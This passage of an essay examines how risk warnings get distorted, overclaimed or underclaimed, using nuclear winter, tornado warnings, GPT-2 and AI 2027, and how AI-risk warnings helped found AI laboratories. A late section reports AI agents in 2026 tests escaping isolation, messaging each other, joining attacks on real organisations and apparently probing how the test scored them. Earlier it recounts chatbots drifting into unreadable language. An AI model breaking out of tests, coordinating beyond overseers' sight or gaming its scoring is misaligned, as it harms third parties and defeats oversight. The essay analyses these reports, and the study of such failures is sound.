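Moussaïd and colleagues found no sign that some categories of information disappeared faster than others. But they categorized information by subject, such as side effects and personal anecdotes, so they did not test whether caveats disappear faster than claims.

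The impression that triclosan was dangerous lasted better than the facts. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the messages became more negative as they got shorter. Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard, and the change correlated at 0.55 with the gap between the message and their earlier view. Speakers who considered triclosan more dangerous also tended to drop more of the reassurance, but this correlation was only 0.25, and the researchers measured those opinions after the conversations, so talking may also have shaped them.

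In computer simulations based on these results, a perfectly balanced message passed among like-minded people drifted towards their existing beliefs. The researchers had programmed the simulated speakers to slant the message towards their own views, so the drift follows from that assumption and is not separate evidence for it. If the assumption holds when people discuss AI, the same careful article could become more frightening in one community and more dismissive in another.

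Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether information about frightening subjects changes more as it is retold. They had 154 participants pass written messages along 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements people wrote about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives.

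Jagiello and Hills say that negativity grew faster for nuclear energy than for additives, but their evidence is weak. The increase along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy but not for additives, which doesn't show that the two increases differed. When they tested for a difference directly, they didn't find one. The two subjects also differ in much more than how frightening they are, and most participants had probably heard about both before.

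Participants dropped 37% of the statements about nuclear energy and 35% of those about additives at each step. At that rate, only about one statement in ten would survive five retellings. The losses were this large even though the messages were written, because participants composed new messages instead of copying the ones they received. Writing helps much less when people put an idea in their own words than when they pass on the original.

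The experiment also tested a correction by splitting each chain in two at the sixth person. In one branch, this person read the original documents along with the latest message, and in the other they saw only the message. Reading the documents reduced the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but it did not significantly reduce the negativity of what people wrote about nuclear energy. This suggests that someone can get the facts right and still pass on the same alarm, though the comparison involved only seven messages in each branch, too few to rule out a useful reduction in negativity.

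People who knew more about the subject beforehand wrote messages that were less negative and changed their minds less. This is more encouraging for advocates who can reach informed audiences than for those introducing a new idea.

Alarming messages do not always spread further than reassuring ones. In a network experiment reported in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could send each other danger signals or safe signals. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, which reused the triclosan articles, reports that stress reduced amplification, contrary to what we'd expect if anxious people simply passed on more anxiety.

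### Exaggeration in the press release

The University of Warwick (2018) announced Jagiello and Hills's study by quoting a claim that the research "explains why our world looks increasingly threatening". This is a lot to conclude from 14 chains of people writing about two subjects. The claim came from the researchers' own side, before any journalist had retold it.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that exaggeration is common in press releases and news stories about health research. They compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories with the original journal articles. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. They looked for advice that was more direct than the article's,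 correlations presented as causes, and studies of animals, cells or simulations presented as findings about people. For example, saying that wine causes a disease would be an exaggeration if the study had found only that people who drink more wine have the disease more often.

| Exaggerated | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
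| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, as the last column shows, but a news story was much more likely to be exaggerated if the press release was. Universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

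Because this study was observational, it can't rule out that everyone tends to exaggerate certain findings. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Before an office published a release, the researchers suggested one of four changes: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases"; an explicit caveat, for instance that the study couldn't show cause and effect; both of these; or, for the control group, only an irrelevant change of synonym.

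The suggestions made little difference. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they hadn't. The headline difference was statistically significant, but the effects on the main text of the stories and on the number of caveats were not. This was partly because press offices could refuse the suggestions, and partly because many had already become more careful, so releases in the two groups ended up much alike.

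Adams and colleagues then compared releases by their wording, ignoring the random assignment. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. This difference is larger but is weaker evidence of cause, because careful releases may differ from careless ones in other ways. Neither analysis found that cautious releases got less coverage, and releases with an explicit statement about cause and effect were somewhat more likely to make the news.

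The same comparison suggests that caution is more likely to survive in the main claim than in a separate caveat. When a press release explicitly stated whether the study could show causation, only 20% of the resulting news stories included such a statement, and almost none did otherwise. In the invented example, the caveat would have a 0.2 chance of surviving a single retelling, not 0.8. For studies that could only show correlation, 64% of stories used cautious language in their main claim when the release did, and 34% did when it didn't. An advocate who writes "AI might" in the main sentence will therefore probably get the uncertainty across more often than one who writes "AI will" and explains the uncertainty three paragraphs later.

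Press offices may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstated causes in 28% of releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after Sumner's study had attracted wide publicity. The samples were small enough that the drop could be due to chance, and the fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) aimed to repeat the original analysis on releases from the same two years.

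Many readers now get a summary from an AI system, which adds another retelling. In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general. In a direct comparison, their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figure may no longer hold. AI summaries could also improve accuracy if people read an AI summary of the original paper instead of a news story about a press release.

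### Paperclips and a secret language

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip thought experiment in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He wanted to show that great intelligence does not guarantee goals that humans would share. A superintelligent machine could in principle have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might then turn the Earth into paperclip factories, even if it understood that nobody had wanted this.

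The version of Bostrom's paperclip example that spread is a prediction that somebody will tell an AI to make paperclips and it will kill everyone. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player, as the AI, ends up consuming the universe. A year later Steven Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that such a brilliant machine would not make such elementary mistakes about what they meant. The first objection is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the danger is real. The second misses Bostrom's point, because the machine in his example hasn't misunderstood anything.

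LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk since 2009, has tried to correct the story by renaming the machine a "squiggle maximizer", which is less misleading but much less memorable. Its reference page explains that paperclips were only an illustration, chosen partly because nobody was likely to build such a machine. It adds that Yudkowsky, who also used the example, had meant an AI that people trained for some other purpose and that ended up with a goal nobody chose. But Bostrom's paper does describe programmers who make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, so readers had reason to take it as a story about bad instructions.

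The story about Facebook's chatbots changed faster. In June 2017, researchers at the company published "Deal or No Deal?", a paper about training chatbots to negotiate over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from conversations between people. When two of them then practised against each other, they drifted from normal English into repetitive strings of words, because the training rewarded good deals but not readable sentences. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English.

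By the end of July, news sites around the world were reporting that Facebook had shut down its AI after it invented its own language, and some said that the engineers had panicked. These reports contained all three kinds of change that Moussaïd's team counted. They distorted the bots' strange English into an invented language, left out the explanation about rewards, and in some cases added the panic.

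Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He said that researchers change the settings of an experiment all the time, and that this is not the same as shutting down an AI. Fact-checkers repeated his point, which is correct, but someone who remembers only the correction may think nothing happened. The bots did stop writing readable English once nothing rewarded them for it, which matters to anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems by reading what they write to each other.

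## What happens when advocates overstate or misdate a danger

People who retell advocates' ideas sometimes exaggerate them, but so do advocates. They may overclaim, which means stating a danger or capability more strongly than the evidence supports, or give a date for a disaster that doesn't happen by then. The usual worry is a false-alarm effect, in which people trust later warnings less because earlier ones did not come true. Advocates can also leave people unprepared by underclaiming, which means stating a danger more weakly than the evidence supports.

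### How much trust a failed prediction costs

In this invented example, a listener is 70% sure that a warner is reliable. Reliable warners' firm predictions fail 30% of the time, and unreliable warners' fail 90% of the time. The warner says that a disaster will happen this year, and it doesn't.

Among 100 warners like this one, 70 would be reliable and 30 unreliable. Of these, 21 reliable warners and 27 unreliable ones would have failed. Since 21 of the 48 failures came from reliable warners, the listener's trust should fall from 70% to 44%. A second failure cuts it to 21%.

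Now suppose the warner had claimed only a 10% risk. When reliable warners say this, the disaster happens 10% of the time, and when unreliable ones say it, 1% of the time. A year without the disaster is likely in both cases, so the listener would learn little from it about whether this warner is reliable.

| Trust in the warner | At the start | After one non-event | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
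| "It will happen" | 70% | 44% | 21% | almost 0% |
| "There is a 10% risk" | 70% | 68% | 66% | 47% |

Eleven or twelve quiet years would do the cautious warner as much damage as one does to the firm warner. But if the listener never hears the 10% or forgets it, they will treat a quiet year as a failed prediction, and the first row applies.

A listener who has lost some trust should sometimes still act on the next warning. At the start, the listener should expect a firm prediction to come true 52% of the time. After two failed predictions, that chance falls to 22%, but a precaution is still worth taking if it costs a tenth of what the disaster would.

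### Tornado warnings

The most useful field evidence comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and record the outcome of each. About three in four are false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%, and expected injuries by between 14% and 32%. This evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons they did not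 account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour by asking people what they had done during severe storms in the past month. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. However, a county's actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated their frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. This is puzzling if false alarms make people less responsive by destroying their trust, since people can hardly lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution in interpreting the result.

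Other researchers have found no effect or the opposite effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44% said they would be more critical of it. Some evidently gave both answers, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do when a warning comes.

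Complacency may also be the wrong explanation when people fail to shelter. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had no safe place to go. The study could not include the people who died, who might have behaved differently.

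False alarms can also delay people's response to later warnings without preventing it. In Carnation, Washington, where a dam's warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic but would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

The evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes reduce protective action, but it doesn't support the common assumption that a few of them make the public stop listening. It is also unclear how well this applies to warnings about technology. One weather service issues nearly all tornado warnings, and within an hour everyone knows whether the tornado came. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, and the warnings are often about something that could happen only once.

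### Firm advice and stated odds

Laboratory experiments can test whether stating a probability protects a warner, as it does in the invented example. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost, 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others, or risk losing 100 tokens. Before each round, some students saw the probability of the loss, some saw a firm recommendation, some saw both, and some saw neither. The recommendations were based on the same probabilities, so a perfectly rational player would have done equally well with either.

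Firm recommendations were better at keeping the students on the course they would have chosen without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to change course. This was because a recommendation to do something unusual lost more credibility when it turned out to be unnecessary. Giving students both a recommendation and a probability captured most of the benefits of each. Advocates who warn about a new danger are nearly always asking people to change course, so this result suggests that false certainty may be especially damaging for them.

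LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found something similar when participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions. In both experiments, people saw many forecasts and soon learned the results, which people hearing warnings about AI risk cannot do. How advocates should word their own uncertainty is a separate question, and they disagree about it.

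### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

In October 1983 the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan warned in *Parade* magazine that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun after a nuclear war. He and his colleagues had estimated how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Black smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the smoke higher, a process called self-lofting. It could stay above the rain clouds for months, and temperatures in the middle of continents might fall by as much as 70 degrees Fahrenheit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned World About Nuclear Winter*, supporters of nuclear weapons criticized Sagan, as did scientists who resented his using his fame for advocacy.

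Other climate modellers soon predicted milder cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be serious but far from apocalyptic.

In January 1991, war in the Gulf threatened to set Kuwait's oil wells on fire. According to Zimmer (1992) in *Discover* magazine, Sagan appeared on the television programme *Nightline* and predicted effects "very similar to the explosion of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815", which had ruined harvests on two continents. Sagan said that starvation seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia, because smoke might cool the Tibetan plateau by a couple of degrees and prevent the summer monsoon.

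This was the most frightening of several forecasts. British and German teams expected local cooling and a normal monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought the worst plausible fires would produce a cloud about as bad as the air at Los Angeles airport on a polluted day. Richard Turco, who had developed the theory with Sagan, knew that Kuwait would produce less than 1% of the smoke of a full nuclear war, and he scaled down his own calculation.

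The monsoon did not fail. The smoke rose no higher than about four miles, partly because it was only about half as dark as expected. It also mixed with water, which probably helped rain wash it out. Firefighters put out the last well in November, although some people had estimated early on that the job would take three years. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20 degrees below normal, but the atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs concluded in *Science* that the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe.

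Turco blamed television for some of the damage. He said that in an interview of a minute or two, "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". The complaint is fair, but Sagan had also written an editorial for the *Los Angeles Times*. In it, according to the Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), he suggested that the fires could demonstrate nuclear winter. This invited the public to judge the theory by the fires, even though it could still be right if they failed to demonstrate it. Sagan later included the prediction among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

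Zimmer wondered whether people would now stop listening to climate scientists about global warming, which would have been a false-alarm effect on a different subject, but he had no evidence that they had. The fires didn't settle the argument about nuclear winter either. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and again found that a large nuclear war would cause years of severe cooling. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires rose on its own into the stratosphere, much as Sagan's group had described. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would put too little soot into the stratosphere to cause a global winter, so the size of the danger is still in dispute.

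The campaign may have achieved part of its aim. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated Soviet leaders to act. A politician's recollection is weak evidence of why he acted fifteen years earlier, but it is a reason not to assume that an exaggerated warning must have backfired.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size and held back the full model because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. Journalists wrote in headlines that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release.

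OpenAI had been more careful than this. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Its evidence was mostly that the text was fluent. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, was the best of ten attempts. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained on his blog that GPT-2 was an expected advance on familiar methods and that the reaction was disproportionate.

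OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy for roughly $50,000 in computing. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found, however, that people thought the model's articles credible and that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

The slow release may have prevented misuse, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing, since misuse didn't noticeably increase after everyone had the model. OpenAI had described a real use of the technology several years before the technology was ready. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites filled with unreliable AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later.

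People who distrust AI companies still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, usually repeating the headlines' version of the story. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed how the wider public received later warnings. Delaying the release did little harm, which is one argument for acting early and admitting that you might be wrong.

### Bioterrorism and open models

In 2023 some advocates argued that companies should not publish the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. These advocates feared that such models would let people without scientific training make dangerous pathogens.

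Two early exercises strongly influenced the debate. In one, at MIT, students without a scientific background questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained information relevant to pandemics. In the other, participants questioned an openly available model whose safeguards researchers had removed. Neither exercise had a comparison group that used only the internet, so neither could show how much the models added. The blogger 1a3orn made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after following the citations in several policy papers and finding that they often led to speculation or to studies without such a comparison group.

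Studies with comparison groups followed in early 2024. RAND, an American policy institute, had teams plan attacks on paper and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI gave written tasks to 100 biology experts and students. Those with a chatbot did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

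However, planning on paper differs from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic benefit for novices from those models, but a smaller, useful benefit remains possible.

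Meanwhile, companies had begun to treat the risk as more serious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding concerned well-resourced attackers, whereas people in 2023 had worried about novices.

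Anyone who said in 2023 that open models already gave novices this ability was overclaiming. It was not overclaiming to say that future models might do so, and the 2026 trial doesn't refute that claim, since it used models from mid-2025 and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer ones. Critics erred in the other direction when they treated the lack of good evidence of a risk as proof that there was none.

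### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story about the next few years, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone around 2030.

The title of *AI 2027* gives roughly the most likely single year in its writers' forecast, but readers who saw only the title would not have known that the writers' median estimates were later. The forecast relied on a rapid rise in the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, and on a judgement that this rise would speed up as AI began to help with research. In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal argued that the assumed speed-up largely determined the forecast, because the equations gave an early date almost regardless of how capable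 AI was at the start. The team accepted some of the criticisms.

In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. The quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best models reached about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the story places two years after publication would take about three years and one month.

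The group graded its own work, but its predictions were specific enough for anyone to check, and it published an unflattering number. The reception was less careful. When the group moved its estimates later at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made a revised forecast sound like a change of plan. In April 2026, after faster progress, the group moved its estimates earlier again.

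It is too early to call the main prediction a false alarm, because 2027, the year in the title, has not yet begun. If the year passes without the events in the story, many people will probably call it one anyway. Readers who took the date as a firm prediction will then lose more trust than the writers' estimates would justify, and the writers will be partly responsible because they chose the title.

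### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers in his own field, tired of hype, were overstating how badly language models failed. Some cited failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. For example, people kept citing a 2017 experiment that fooled reading-comprehension programs by adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage, even though later programs coped much better. Others tested a model on questions chosen because that same model got them wrong, then reported the low score without explaining how the questions were chosen.

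Bowman thought researchers who played down a technology would lose credibility once the public could see that it worked, which is the false-alarm effect in reverse. He also thought playing it down would leave people less prepared for harms from capable systems, including ones that did not exist yet. He did not measure any loss of trust, but his argument is a useful reply to the idea that playing down a technology is always the responsible choice.

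Forecasters have underestimated AI too. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

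A forecast can reflect the evidence at the time and still turn out too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It becomes underclaiming when people keep using it to reassure others after the evidence has changed. These examples also leave out forecasts that proved too optimistic, such as several car companies' promises of self-driving cars by about 2020.

People who warn of a danger have a personal reason to understate it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens. In one study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk than for warning of a likely but moderate one, although the instructions described both as equally important to prepare for. In another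 study, people judged the same warning less justified when the disaster did not occur, and so did judges and lawyers.

Most warnings that people decide not to give go unseen, so the public record makes overclaiming look like the more common mistake. Weather forecasters, however, can count the warnings they didn't give. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that over one period the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected in advance fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by trading one for the other.

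The incidents of 2026 made underclaiming about AI agents easier to see. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

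AI systems have now gotten out of their test environments, which critics had for years dismissed as science fiction. The people who ran these tests also seem to have understated the danger by relying on barriers that did not hold. Their mistake had more practical consequences, because it harmed real companies. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The incidents are good evidence that agents can and sometimes will exceed their authority, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take control of the world. An advocate who presents them as proof of an attempted takeover would be overstating the danger again.

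### Wrong about the date, right about the danger

A warning usually includes claims about how the harm would happen, how bad it would be, and when. The date is often the least certain claim but the easiest to check. Zimmer gives the example of 1970s simulations of the ozone layer's destruction, which were wildly inaccurate even though the basic principle was right.

The more precisely advocates date a danger, the more a missed date should lower listeners' belief that the danger is real. Suppose one listener thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. After two years without it, the listener should lower the 50% only to 44%. A second listener, who was certain that the danger would arrive within two years if it was real, should conclude that it is not real. Kokotajlo's readers are like the first listener if they remember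 his range of dates, and like the second if they remember only the title.

This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can defend a failed prediction by moving the date. Katja Grace writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if someone warns of many unlikely events, most of them shouldn't happen even if the person is right, but that this also gives an alarmist an excuse for any number of false alarms. She proposes collecting large records of people's predictions and scoring them, so that someone gets credit if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

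Forecasters can't build a track record of predicting the end of civilisation, because the first correct prediction would also be the last. But people can check the earlier steps in a forecast. Sagan's theory required smoke to loft itself, and the oil fires in Kuwait showed that oil smoke did this less than he had assumed. *AI 2027* predicted certain test scores by certain months, and progress was slower. Both misses were reasons to revise the estimate of the danger or its date, but not to drop the subject.

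A wrong date can do harm even when the danger is real. A government that expects the danger in 2027 may spend its money on whatever it can finish by then and neglect research that takes ten years. If nothing happens, it may cut the budget in 2028 and be less ready when the danger arrives in 2031 than if nobody had named a year.

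## When listeners take up the promise and drop the warning

People who warn that a powerful technology may end in disaster are also saying that it will do extraordinary things. Listeners can accept the promise and ignore the warning, much as researchers adopted the word "nanotechnology" and its hopes but not the machines Drexler proposed. In AI, some listeners set out to build the technology they had been warned about.

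To warn about a technology, an advocate first has to explain why it is possible, because people won't fear a machine they think can't be built. The explanation reaches people with money or skill who had thought the subject fanciful. Some become convinced that the machine would be valuable and think the danger remote. Others believe in the danger but expect someone to build the machine regardless, and they trust themselves more than others to do it. Both groups start building. Their progress then shows everyone else that the machine can be built, and people who distrust them become alarmed and start a rival project.

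A warning also helped start the American atomic bomb programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany might be working on them. Later British research probably did more than the letter to turn the programme into a serious effort. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known this.

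### Attention hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls part of this mechanism an attention hazard. It is a type of information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. An attention hazard arises from merely drawing attention to "particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", even if they are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and may not know which would work best. Defenders who keep discussing the method they fear most show him which one to choose.

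The best-known example is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, on a computer that the reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small weapons programme, though it apparently never produced anything usable.

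Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts often lead people to infer that the secret must be valuable. He also admits that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he says one likes to believe that it reduces risk on balance. He offers no evidence either way, because his aim was to list the ways information can do harm, not to estimate how common they are.

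Bostrom's example is an enemy looking for a weapon, but the founders of the AI laboratories mostly said they wanted to protect people, and several had learned of the danger from him. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015, in a post describing superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By the end of that year they had co-founded OpenAI.

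### From a conference to three laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, before he concluded that such a machine would probably be disastrous. The investor Peter Thiel funded the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to an account on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, the laboratory Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

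This shows that the people who worried about AI gave DeepMind a useful introduction, but the founders already wanted to build general AI and might have found the money elsewhere. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, also took the danger seriously, saying in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Thiel is a clearer case of a listener who dropped the warning. In a lecture that Gizmodo reports, he described the Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

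Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 alarmed Musk. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that OpenAI came about because of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. This account helped Musk's case that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, but emails from the time support part of it. In a 2016 message quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

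Altman gave his reasons in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, before there was any dispute to litigate. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

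A month later Altman sent Musk a plan whose first point was to create the first general AI. The two had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way to release it, along with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety, according to the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He expected more people to support the letter by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The founders still remembered the warning, but they decided to start building before they published it.

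They had motives besides safety, at least later. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small model soon would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison posted the email after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. A jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) record, but it was deciding Musk's legal claims and had no reason to consider whether OpenAI had made the world safer.

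Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, led its first funding round. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the founders expected the company to make AI across the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. They planned to build carefully, publish their safety methods, and use competition for staff and customers to make rivals copy them, which he calls a "race to the top".

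Altman himself posted in February 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the post, interprets it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been publicly blaming Altman for humanity's likely doom.

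Altman is a good source on why he helped found OpenAI, and the conference supports what he wrote about DeepMind. The claim "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe. Warnings about extinction didn't prompt the work of the Toronto researchers who set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, or of the Google team that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

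### Was it coming anyway?

The founders argue in their defence that someone was going to build advanced AI, so it is better for people who fear it to build it. Yudkowsky rejects this, and has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

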